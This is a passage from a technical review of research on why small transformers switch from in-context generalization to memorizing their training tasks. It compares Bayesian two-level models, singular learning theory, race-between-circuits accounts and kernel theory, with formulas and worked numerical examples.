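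$$\eta = \log\frac{p(M \mid S)}{p(G \mid S)} = \log\frac{p(S \mid M)}{p(S \mid G)} + \log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)}$$

The first term on the right measures how much better M fits the training data. Let ΔL be the difference between the two predictors' average losses on training sequences. For an ideal Bayesian learner, each sequence would add ΔL to the log odds. Even a gap of 0.2 nats would produce odds of almost 500 million to 1 after 100 sequences. Networks change their behavior far more slowly, so the model replaces the number of sequences with a smaller *effective sample size*.

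To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the training loss follows a power law, as it often does in practice:

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Here N is the number of training steps so far, and A, α and γ are constants. Adding up A/n^α over steps n = 1 to N gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Dividing that total by the loss that an ideal Bayesian is assumed to remove in one update gives the effective sample size, γN^(1−α). If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

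This derivation is loose. The divisor is the predictor's own average loss, so γ should differ between M and G and change with the number of tasks. But the model uses one γ for both predictors and every number of tasks.

### The price of complexity

The second term in the log odds is the prior, which expresses the simplicity bias. It depends on the predictor's *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. A standard prior in the theory of computation gives each predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program length halves the probability. Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−K^β) instead, where the constant β accounts for the difference between how short a predictor's program is and how easily a transformer learns the predictor.

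No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the paper estimates it by file compression. Each predictor is written as a short Python program, together with any data it needs, and the estimate is the smallest size in bits that four standard compression tools achieve. For urns, the generalizing predictor needs only the code for Laplace's rule. The memorizing predictor also needs a table of every listed urn, so its file grows with the number of urns.

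The prior log odds depend heavily on the constant β. Suppose the two files are 80,000 and 8,000 bits long. The prior log odds against M are about 50,000 nats with β = 1, but only about 134 nats with β = 0.5.

Putting the two terms together gives

$$\eta = \underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L}_{\text{advantage in fit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr)}_{\text{cost in complexity}},$$

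and the network's forecast is

$$w\,M(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) + (1-w)\,G(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The team fits only α, β and γ to the network's outputs. The loss gap and the file sizes come from the two predictors and the training data, so the team can compute them before training any network.

### Time to transience

At the start of training, the first term is close to zero and complexity decides, so the simpler generalizing predictor has almost all the weight. The evidence then grows with every step while the cost stays fixed. The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero, which happens at step

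$$N^* = \left[\frac{\text{cost in complexity}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With illustrative values of α = 0.5, γ = 1 and a cost of 20, a loss gap of 0.2 gives a fraction of 100, so N\* is 100², or 10,000 steps. Halving the gap to 0.1 doubles the fraction to 200, which quadruples N\* to 40,000 because evidence grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

| Training steps | Weight on M, loss gap 0.2 | Weight on M, loss gap 0.1 |
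|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 |
| 8,100 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| 12,100 | 0.88 | 0.0001 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. It lengthens the table of tasks, which raises the complexity penalty, and it makes the table cover the space of possible tasks more densely, which shrinks the loss gap. A training run of fixed length may end before the switch happens. On this account, the task diversity threshold and transience are the same process observed at different points.

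The model therefore explains why a network first learns a predictor with a higher loss and later loses it. It explains less well why the network learns this particular predictor rather than another imperfect one. The generalizing predictor's simplicity helps explain this, but the model also assumes that this predictor is the only alternative to memorizing the whole list. For example, its hypotheses don't include a predictor that stores only some of the tasks, although *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found networks that behaved this way.

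### Fits to trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model to the 72 maps of training time and task diversity described in the previous section, using a separate set of three constants for each map. They used 80% of the conditions for fitting and the other 20% for testing. The model's forecasts were close to the networks' in all three settings.

| Setting | Match with the networks' outputs | Correlation of weight on M with relative distance |
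|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The fit is impressive mainly because the model has so few adjustable constants. Park and colleagues' weighted average needed new weights at every checkpoint, which would mean more than 900 weights for a typical map here. The two-level model replaces those weights with a formula that also applies to conditions left out of the fit.

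The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The held-out conditions come from the same grid of steps and task counts as the fitted ones, so they mostly test the formula within the range it was fitted on. The correlations in the last column also aren't independent support, because the relative distances, though not fitted directly, summarize the same outputs the model was fitted to.

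All three constants are necessary. Without β, the model penalized complexity far more than the networks did. Without α, it switched to memorization much too quickly. β also fell roughly exponentially as the network's feed-forward layers got wider, which matches the greater tendency of wide networks to memorize. But width doesn't appear in the formula, so the model describes this effect by refitting β and doesn't predict it.

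### New predictions

The formula implies three predictions about how the switch happens. First, for a fixed number of tasks, relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The urn networks did follow such curves, but the team let the height of each curve's plateau vary, although under the model it should be 1.

The second prediction is that behavior should change fastest near the point where the two predictors have equal weight. The team confirmed this using the S-shaped curves they had already fitted, not the raw measurements. Since any such curve changes quickly around its middle, the confirmation adds little to the first result.

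A better test is the prediction that the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks. Suppose four times as many tasks make the memorizing predictor's file four times as long. With β = 0.5, the penalty for its length roughly doubles, and with α = 0.5, the time then quadruples. The shrinking loss gap delays the switch further, so the time more than quadruples. In the urn experiment, time to transience did grow faster than the number of urns. The team trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but used 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. In these two long runs, the switch came later than predicted.

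If the memorizing and generalizing predictors make almost identical forecasts, the loss gap is close to zero and the predicted time is extremely long. But for any finite list with a nonzero loss gap, the model predicts that the memorizing predictor eventually outweighs the generalizing one, despite evidence for a limit in experiments with Markov chains.

### Where the model needs help

The model doesn't apply at the beginning of training. For an untrained network, it would put almost all the weight on the generalizing predictor, even though such a network cannot predict anything. The team therefore leaves out early checkpoints and starts the analysis once some average of the two predictors matches the network reasonably well. They chose the cutoff by inspection, and it is stricter for regression than for the other two tasks.

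The complexity estimate also failed in three conditions of the classification task, where networks trained on few 16-dimensional items went straight to memorization. The model didn't predict this because the two predictors had similar losses and file sizes. The team multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five in these conditions, which improved the fit, though the model still gave memorization too little weight in some cases. Comparing an item with others in the prompt may well be harder for a transformer than the code length suggests. But the correction relies on the behavior the model was supposed to predict, so these conditions don't support the complexity measure.

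The model also doesn't explain why relative distance often levels off below 1 when the learning rate is constant. Wurgaft and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate during training, by analogy with sampling methods that find the best solution more reliably if they "cool" slowly. This brought some networks closer to the predicted curve, but the benefit could disappear in longer runs. In regression, it worked when the learning rate was first warmed up over 500 steps but not over 5,000, a difference the formula doesn't account for.

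Finally, the team tested the model's forecasts only on sequences from tasks seen in training. The model describes well how networks move between two predictors on those sequences, but its forecasts remain largely untested on new tasks, where the choice of predictor matters most.

### Too little data or too little training

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied the same urn task and derived when memorization should set in without fitting any constants. They consider an ideal Bayesian who knows the number of urns and colors but has to learn the urns' contents from the training data. With D urns, K colors and n training draws in total, this learner's average extra loss over the memorizing predictor is about

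$$\frac{D\,(K-1)}{2\,n}.$$

Memorization therefore becomes possible when the number of draws is well above D × K. One-layer transformers followed this rule closely when trained on datasets of different sizes, with the best training settings chosen for each. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of urns.

This doesn't contradict the faster growth that Wurgaft and colleagues found, because they counted training steps rather than data. Their network trained on 512 urns with 8 colors each, so it had 4,096 probabilities to learn, and every training step supplied 8,192 new draws. After 100 steps, the ideal Bayesian's extra loss would be about 0.002 nats per draw, yet the team studied the switch over a run of 10 million steps.

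The network therefore had, almost from the start, enough information to memorize the urns. It memorized them later because training was slow to turn that information into new behavior. The two-level model captures this delay with its fitted constants but doesn't derive it, which is why Cagnetta and Christensen call the framework "phenomenological".

### Same number of tasks, different timing

An experiment in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* poses a more direct problem for measuring complexity by file size. The experimenters trained 12-layer transformers on three lists of 256 regression tasks. The lists had the same average and the same spread in every direction, but differed in *kurtosis*, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. Measured relative to a bell curve, the first list had the kurtosis of an ordinary random sample, the second had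 30% of that value, and the third had zero.

All the networks approached ridge regression at first. The network with the ordinary list then began to memorize, and the one with reduced kurtosis did so later. The one with no kurtosis generalized throughout training.

The two altered lists contain the same number of tasks and should compress to about the same size. Their memorizing predictors also had similar losses, and the paper reports that the slight differences don't explain the timing. The two-level formula would therefore predict nearly the same time to transience for both. The experiment suggests that the timing depends on how hard a particular list is for a network to learn, which a file compressor doesn't measure. The paper attributes the difference in timing to networks learning simple statistical features of the task list before complicated ones.

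### Measuring complexity inside the network

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had already explained transience as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measured complexity in the network itself. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the eight-coefficient regression task, using lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks. Each longer list contained all the tasks in the shorter ones, so they could compare every network on the same first task.

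Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's outputs on 512 sequences from that task throughout training, then looked for the directions in which the outputs varied most. The second direction largely matched the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although the method used neither predictor as an input. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to dMMSE, but as the number of tasks grew, their paths bent increasingly towards ridge first. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge. The first two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, and this method can produce curved paths even from random motion. They rely on these paths only because errors on new tasks showed the same pattern.

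Their explanation uses *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that describes Bayesian inference over a network's weights. For a large number n of training examples, it gives the log odds of a memorizing solution over a generalizing one as approximately

$$n\,(\ell_G - \ell_M) \;-\; (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\,\log n,$$

where ℓ is a solution's loss and λ is its *local learning coefficient*. This coefficient is a kind of effective parameter count. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the solution doesn't need precise weights and its coefficient is low. The team estimated it by randomly moving the weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rose.

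The formula resembles Wurgaft and colleagues', but the evidence grows in proportion to n and the complexity penalty grows slowly instead of staying fixed, so the timing predictions differ. If the memorizing solution's coefficient is higher by 50 and its loss is lower by 0.01, the switch to it comes at about 54,500 examples. Halving the loss gap moves the switch to about 117,000 examples, a little more than double. The two-level model with α = 0.5 predicts that the switch would take four times as long. An experiment that changed the loss gap while keeping the complexity similar could distinguish between the two models.

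The measurements support the general idea. The loss gap shrank as the number of tasks grew, and the coefficient of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of the generalizing networks at around the number of tasks where transience began. But above 32 tasks, the memorizing coefficient unexpectedly leveled off, perhaps because those networks only partly implemented dMMSE. The method also needs a trained network that has reached the solution being measured, and with long lists, no network became a memorizer. For these reasons, the account makes qualitative predictions but does not forecast the network's outputs.

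Like the two-level model, the theory predicts that memorization should always win eventually, while the networks with long lists showed no sign of leaving ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons:

- The network may be too small to store a long list accurately enough to beat ridge. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds.
- Training may have been too short. But near the threshold, the best performance on new tasks came well before the end of training.
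- The network may lose its ability to change. A general fall in the coefficient occurred at around the same time, and earlier work had linked a similar fall to many internal weights shrinking towards zero.
- Training by gradient steps may simply not follow Bayesian inference over weights closely enough.

They reach no firm conclusion. They also point out that the threshold may be a case of non-Bayesian *pretraining*, in which training fails to follow the Bayesian odds, rather than non-Bayesian in-context learning.

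### Simplicity within a single prompt

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, also argue that training favors simplicity, but mainly in the rule a network infers from one prompt. Their argument uses *prequential coding*, a way to compress data by predicting each item from the ones before it. An item costs −log₂ of the probability it received, so better predictions give a shorter code:

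$$\text{code length} = \sum_{i} -\log_2 p(d_{i+1} \mid d_1, \dots, d_i)$$

Under Laplace's rule, for example, the sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/12 and takes about 3.6 bits to encode. Language models minimize this same total code length in pretraining. To keep the total short, a learner must predict well after only a few examples, which is difficult if it fits an overly complex rule to them. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training favors simple rules that fit the data well.

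To test this, they trained otherwise identical transformers to recall the label of an example already in the prompt. These networks did worse on new examples than networks trained in the usual way when the prompt was short, but the difference disappeared in long prompts. Given noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the recall-trained networks fitted needlessly complicated polynomials, while the others fitted simpler curves.

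The usual training objective doesn't guarantee that in-context learning will succeed. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a small network trained from scratch on each set of examples did better than in-context learning, given enough data. GPT-4 (released in 2023) did worse on the same game than a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer.

This kind of simplicity doesn't by itself explain transience. If all prompts come from a finite list of tasks, the memorizing predictor gives the shortest average code, so the objective favors it from the beginning. The two-level model adds a penalty for the complexity of the predictor itself. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the learner also has a description length, but next-token loss doesn't include it.

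They also criticize Bayesian explanations because a suitable hidden prior can be proposed after almost any result. They suggest instead that the networks Raventós and colleagues studied may have lacked the capacity to store a complex prior. This is just as much an explanation after the fact, and it fails for networks that later memorize the same list.

### One Bayesian with a mixed prior

The two-level model's weights come from training and depend only on the number of steps and tasks. The prompt affects the forecast of each predictor but not the weight between them. A single Bayesian who was unsure which predictor was right would also use the prompt to decide:

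$$\log\frac{p(M \mid S, \text{prompt})}{p(G \mid S, \text{prompt})} = \eta + \log\frac{M(\text{prompt})}{G(\text{prompt})}$$

Here M(prompt) and G(prompt) are the probabilities that the two predictors assign to the whole prompt. This Bayesian has a mixed prior, like the one in the first section, that covers both the listed urns and all possible urns.

In this example, training gives equal weights to Laplace's rule and the earlier predictor, which includes only the 80% and 30% urns. The prompt comes from an urn that is half red, so it is not one of those two.

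| Draws, half of them red | Memorizing | Generalizing | Fixed equal weights | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With fixed weights, the forecast gets worse as the prompt grows and settles at 0.40. With the mixed prior, the 100 draws favor the generalizing predictor by about 1,500 to 1, and the forecast is 0.50. The two accounts differ far less on a prompt from a listed urn. After 80 reds in 100 draws, the memorizing predictor forecasts 0.80 and Laplace's rule forecasts 0.79, so any weighting of the two gives almost the same forecast. Tests on familiar tasks, like those of Wurgaft and colleagues, therefore do a poor job of distinguishing the accounts.

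A better experiment would use a checkpoint from the middle of the switch, when the network is about equally close to both predictors. Researchers would give the network prompts of increasing length, some from listed tasks and some from new ones, and estimate the weight on the memorizing predictor at each length. If training fixes the weight, the estimates should not change with prompt length for either kind of task. If the network has a mixed prior, the weight should rise with prompt length for listed tasks and fall for new ones. The new tasks should be far from any on the list, so that the two predictors still disagree after many examples.

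Existing results favor fixed weights. Park and colleagues found that weights fitted on familiar Markov chains also predicted the errors on new ones, whereas a mixed prior should shift towards the generalizing predictor on new chains. Transience also favors them. Suppose training has raised the odds of the memorizing predictor to 99 to 1. After the 100 half-red draws, a mixed prior would still forecast 0.49, so the network would hardly seem to have lost its ability to handle new urns. Fixed weights would give 0.30, a clear decline like the one in real networks. However, neither result shows what happens to the weights as a single prompt grows.

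The accounts also differ when a network continues a prompt from its own predictions. After the 100 half-red draws, the mixed prior's average forecast stays at 0.50. With fixed equal weights, the forecast starts at 0.40, so the network generates more blue balls than red. The generalizing part updates on these draws and its forecast falls, while the memorizing part stays at 0.30. After 300 generated draws, the average forecast falls to about 0.35. A network that follows the two-level model would therefore fail the martingale test, though each of its two predictors would pass it on its own.

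## Explanations of the switch from the mechanics of learning

The two-level model predicts how a network's forecasts change during training, but it doesn't describe how the weights change. Several groups instead start from the weights and study how quickly *gradient descent* builds each predictor. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These groups' accounts don't assume a learner that weighs hypotheses.

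### A race between copying and memorizing

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) simplified Chan's classification task. They made a list of K items, each a random point in 63 dimensions with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A prompt shows N = 100 of these items with their labels, followed by a target that is one of the 100. The network can copy the target's label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

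Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The model memorized the labels and failed on new items when the list had far fewer than about 10,000 items, but learned to copy when it had far more.

An obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room to store labels. To test this, Nguyen and Reddy built a smaller model that keeps the two solutions apart. Its score for the label +1 is

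$$\text{score} = \phi(x) + w \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x}}.$$

Here φ(x) is the feed-forward network's prediction for the target x, and ℓⱼ is the label of the j-th item in the prompt. The number β sets how strongly attention favors items similar to the target, and w sets how much the copied label counts. The matching item gets 1% of the attention when β = 0, about 60% when β = 5, and about 97% when β = 8.

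Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}.$$

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1. Since w and β reinforce each other, copying grows slowly for a long time and then speeds up sharply. Memorization lowers c₁, which slows the growth of copying, because examples the network already gets right hardly change the weights. Copying never develops if memorization finishes first.

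Without any memorization, copying would take a time of about

$$t_{\text{copy}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0},$$

where β₀ is the random starting value of β. With memorization, copying develops when 2∫c₁dt reaches this value. Write T_K for the total that this integral would reach in endless training on K items. Copying then wins the race if t_copy is less than T_K.

Nguyen and Reddy measured T_K by training feed-forward networks alone on lists of 500 to 50,000 items. It was finite for all of them, so the networks had room for lists well above the threshold. It also grew roughly as K^0.7, which gives a threshold of

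$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7}\, e^{-\beta_0/0.7}.$$

Doubling the prompt length should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. In the full transformer, the threshold grew as N^1.41, close to the predicted N^1.43. This is strong evidence because the 0.7 used in the prediction came from networks that had no attention layer and did no copying.

The theory also predicts that copying is harder to learn when every prompt has exactly 50 labels of each kind. When labels are random, the target's label is slightly more often the majority label in the prompt, so even a crude average of the labels helps and pushes w in the right direction. Balancing the labels removes this push, and far more of the transformers failed to learn copying when the labels were balanced.

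However, the two-part model is an assumption, and Nguyen and Reddy had to measure the speed of memorization because no theory predicts it. They also don't rule out capacity limits in other cases. If a network can't store the whole list, T_K is infinite and copying eventually develops. The same happens if item frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of at most 1, because the network never memorizes enough of the rare items.

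### Same data, different outcomes

Small differences in β₀ matter most near the threshold. Suppose that T_K is 250 and that c₁ falls exponentially from one half. With 100 items in the prompt, the formulas give these times:

| Starting value β₀ | Time needed without memorization | Time when copying develops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 205 | 430 |
| 0.10 | 227 | 594 |
| 0.02 | 246 | 1,016 |
| 0.00 | 251 | Never |
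| −0.10 | 277 | Never |

Copying develops after time 1,016 only if β₀ lies between about 0.003 and 0.02, so in most runs it develops either fairly soon or not at all.

Nguyen and Reddy found this split when they trained about 250 transformers near the threshold, with different random starting weights. The split may also explain the two clusters that Kirsch and colleagues found in image classification.

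### How copying fades

Once copying works, the loss in the two-part model is approximately

$$c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where λ is the strength of a penalty on w. The factor c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the feed-forward network memorizes. Copying makes e^(−w) small, so there is little loss left to drive memorization, which continues very slowly. As it does, the benefit of a large w shrinks while the penalty stays the same. With λ = 0.001, the best value of w is 5.2 when c₃ is 1, 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and 0.09 when c₃ is 0.0001. By then the network has practically stopped copying.

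Without the penalty, w keeps growing and copying doesn't fade. The full transformer likewise showed transience only when the penalty was heavier on attention than on the feed-forward network. This agrees with Singh's 2023 results on penalizing separate layers. But in-context learning also faded in Singh's networks without any penalty, so this mechanism can't explain every case of transience.

### Induction heads and shared parts

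Nguyen and Reddy's network can copy with a single attention layer because each token contains both an item and its label. In most sequences, the item and label are separate tokens, and copying takes two steps. Suppose the prompt contains A followed by B, and later A again. A first-layer attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) adds a record of A to the position of B. When A returns, a second-layer head, called the *induction head*, finds the position with that record and copies B.

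In their 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues studied what happens to this circuit when in-context learning fades. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on 12,800 character classes. Each prompt had two labeled drawings and a third to classify. As in the earlier experiments, the network first copied labels from the prompt and later relied on labels stored in its weights, choosing among those that appeared in the prompt.

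The second layer does nearly the same job in both strategies. It finds the right label in the prompt and copies it. The first layer's job changes. During in-context learning, it passes information about each drawing to the label after it. Later, each label attends to itself, which probably lets the network retrieve what that label's character looks like. The second layer can then compare the new drawing with a stored character instead of a drawing in the prompt.

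Two experiments support this. Replacing each checkpoint's second-layer weights with those from the end of training hardly changed its behavior, except very early in training. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the network's strategy from changing.

Because the strategies share parts, learning one can help a network learn the other. The team changed the labels at random from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could solve the task. A new network learned this task very slowly, but quickly when given the second-layer weights from the finished run.

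Those weights might have helped only because the finished network had once copied labels. The team therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on prompts where the right label was present but the matching drawing was not. These weights still helped, but only if they were saved between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Once that network had fully learned to use stored labels, switching it to the ordinary data no longer produced in-context learning.

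Singh and colleagues summarize this mix of cooperation and competition in a small mathematical model:

$$\text{loss} = \left(E_{\text{copy}} + \mu\right) E_{\text{stored}} + \text{competition}$$

The two E terms are the errors of the two strategies, which share some parameters. The competition term penalizes having both first-layer roles at once. If μ is positive, only the stored-label strategy can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually dominates even if copying develops first. If μ is zero, the strategy that develops faster dominates permanently.

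This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. Normally, the prompt contains a different drawing of the character to be classified, which makes copying harder. When the team used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers.

Nguyen and Reddy treat copying and memorizing as largely independent, linked only through the loss they both reduce. Singh's results show that this isn't true of every network. The difference may come from the architecture, since a network without feed-forward layers has to use attention for both strategies.

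### Circuits for four predictors

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* again uses Markov chains with ten symbols, and compares two-layer transformers with four Bayesian predictors that correspond to Park's four algorithms. To find the circuit behind each predictor, the researchers replaced the signals between parts of the network with their averages, one connection at a time, and measured how much the network's predictions changed.

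| Predictor | First attention layer | Rest of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages over the whole prompt | Turns the symbol frequencies into a forecast |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages over the whole prompt | Uses the frequencies and the current symbol to recall a stored table |
| Bigram inference | Looks at the previous symbol | An induction head finds earlier uses of the current symbol and averages what followed |
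| Bigram retrieval | Looks at the previous symbol | Averages information from all the pairs, then recalls a stored table |

The researchers call the last circuit a *task recognition head*. Its average is a list of numbers, the *task vector*, that identifies the chain. When they replaced the task vector from one chain's prompt with one from another's, the network made its forecasts from the other chain's table. Further tests suggest that the vector represents the posterior over the listed chains rather than the pair frequencies. These results are more direct evidence of Bayesian computation than a match in forecasts, but they apply only to the memorizing circuit.

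The study also separates two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized without ever forming an induction head. Among 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains, some formed one early and others never did, as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment. Two interventions support the idea of a race:

- Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold.
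- Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold about tenfold.

A capacity limit seems to set the second threshold, at an estimated 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks generalize first and memorize later. Above the second, they should never switch to memorization. The evidence is that the wait before memorization begins grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. The part of the wait that this formula describes is nine times as long for 6,000 chains as for 4,000.

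To find the source of the limit, the researchers built a simplified version of the task recognition head. The number of chains at which this version lost its advantage over bigram inference grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the part that recalls the tables cut that number of chains by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that reads the symbol pairs made almost no difference. Recalling the right table therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than recognizing the chain.

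The simplified circuit could also generalize. With a long enough task vector and enough chains, it came close to bigram inference without an induction head.

### Transience without learned circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* uses Raventós's linear regression task to study *kernel machines*, which have no learned circuits. They make predictions by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity. Training changes how much each comparison counts, but it can't create new internal features, so an induction head can't form.

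The theory writes the memorizing predictor, dMMSE, as a sum of polynomials in the numbers in the prompt. A kernel machine learns the low-degree terms first because they need less data:

- The degree-1 term predicts with the average of the training tasks.
- The main degree-3 term multiplies each output by its input and by the new input, which gives Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_new), up to a constant. For long prompts, this is close to ridge regression.
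- Most of the important terms of higher degree depend on finer statistics of the task list, such as its skewness and kurtosis. They pull the estimate towards the listed tasks.

A bell curve is fully described by its average and spread, so the generalizing predictor hardly needs the higher-degree terms. It is approximately the memorizing predictor without those terms. A learner that adds terms in order of degree therefore passes close to the generalizing predictor on its way to memorizing. This also explains why a network would learn this imperfect predictor instead of another, which the two-level model leaves partly open.

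The theory also predicts that, for prompts with L examples and d coefficients, a kernel machine needs about L²d²/2 training prompts to learn the degree-3 terms, or about 8,200 with 16 examples and eight coefficients. The main term then captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the generalizing solution, which is 64% in this example, so the solution matches ridge only roughly when prompts are short.

The predicted error curves matched kernel machines trained on up to 50,000 prompts, with no constants fitted to the training runs. Memorization takes far more data, so the study tested it with networks whose random features stayed fixed. Their error on new tasks was lowest when they had learned the degree-3 term, then rose after about 10 million prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* gives a related result for linear attention, where different combinations of weights approach their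 final values at different rates that depend largely on the training data.

One experiment used only four training tasks with three coefficients each, chosen to average zero and to spread equally in every direction. A network with fixed features generalized almost perfectly and still hadn't memorized the tasks after a billion prompts. But each prompt had 96 examples, so ridge regression was already nearly optimal on the four tasks, and memorizing them could have improved the network's predictions only slightly.

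Fixed features also make memorization unusually slow. On tasks with eight coefficients, these networks moved away from the memorizing predictor when trained on more than four tasks, whereas Raventós's transformers still followed it when trained on 64. The evidence that transformers learn in a similar order comes mainly from the kurtosis experiment in the previous section. The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

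### Induction heads and the complexity prior

Wurgaft's urn networks showed that transience doesn't require induction heads, and the fixed-feature models confirm this. Induction heads are still part of the explanation in tasks where networks use them. In the Markov experiments, they account for the sudden improvement on new chains, and the time they take to form helps determine the lower threshold.

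A complexity prior may not be needed as a separate assumption either. In the kernel theory, the learner also favors simplicity, but this preference follows from the order in which it learns polynomial terms. Simplicity is then measured by polynomial degree rather than by the length of a computer program. This could explain the simplicity bias in the two-level model, at least for regression.

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the speed of learning matters more than simplicity. Program length can't capture the difference between learning to copy a label from a prompt of 100 items and from one of 200. The copying program is equally long for both, but the network takes twice as long to learn it for the longer prompt.

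### Where the predictions agree and conflict

The Bayesian and mechanical accounts are partly compatible because they describe learning at different levels. Both predict that more tasks favor generalization, because a longer list of tasks has a higher complexity cost in the two-level model and takes longer to memorize in the race model. Wurgaft and colleagues call their approach "top-down" and suggest connecting it with studies of gradient descent. Gautam Reddy co-wrote their paper, the one with Nguyen, and the Markov-chain study.

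The two-level model and the race model differ on what sets the threshold. In the two-level model, the generalizing predictor is available from the start, and the threshold depends on losses, program lengths and training time. In the race model, a network has to build the generalizing solution before it finishes memorizing. The experiment that slowed the induction circuit supports the race model. It left the training data and the two predictors unchanged, so the two-level formula would predict the same threshold unless its constants were fitted again.

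The two-level model predicts that the time to transience grows faster than proportionally with the number of tasks but stays finite as long as memorizing lowers the loss. The kernel theory also predicts that memorization eventually replaces generalization. The capacity account, by contrast, predicts an infinite time above about 7,000 chains. Experiments near that number could distinguish these accounts, but the two groups would first need to measure the time in the same way. Wurgaft and colleagues record when a network is equally close to both predictors, while the Markov-chain study records when the network's training loss falls below that of the generalizing predictor.

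Both approaches predict that larger networks memorize more. The two-level model represents this as a weaker complexity penalty, fitted separately for each width. Park and colleagues suggest that wider networks learn the retrieval algorithms faster, which would explain why their wider networks needed many more chains before bigram inference appeared. According to the capacity account, a longer task vector or a deeper recall circuit raises the upper threshold.

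Faster memorization doesn't always mean that in-context learning fades earlier. In Singh's 2025 experiments, it faded much more slowly in the 12-layer transformer than in the two-layer one. The larger network also had longer prompts and feed-forward layers, so its size may not be the reason.

The clearest difference concerns random initialization. The two-level model gives one weight for each combination of training steps and tasks, so it predicts the same forecasts for every run. But near the lower threshold, some networks generalize and others memorize. A weight of one half might match the average of many runs without matching any single network. Reinterpreting the weight as the share of runs that memorize would mean the formula no longer predicts an individual network's forecasts.
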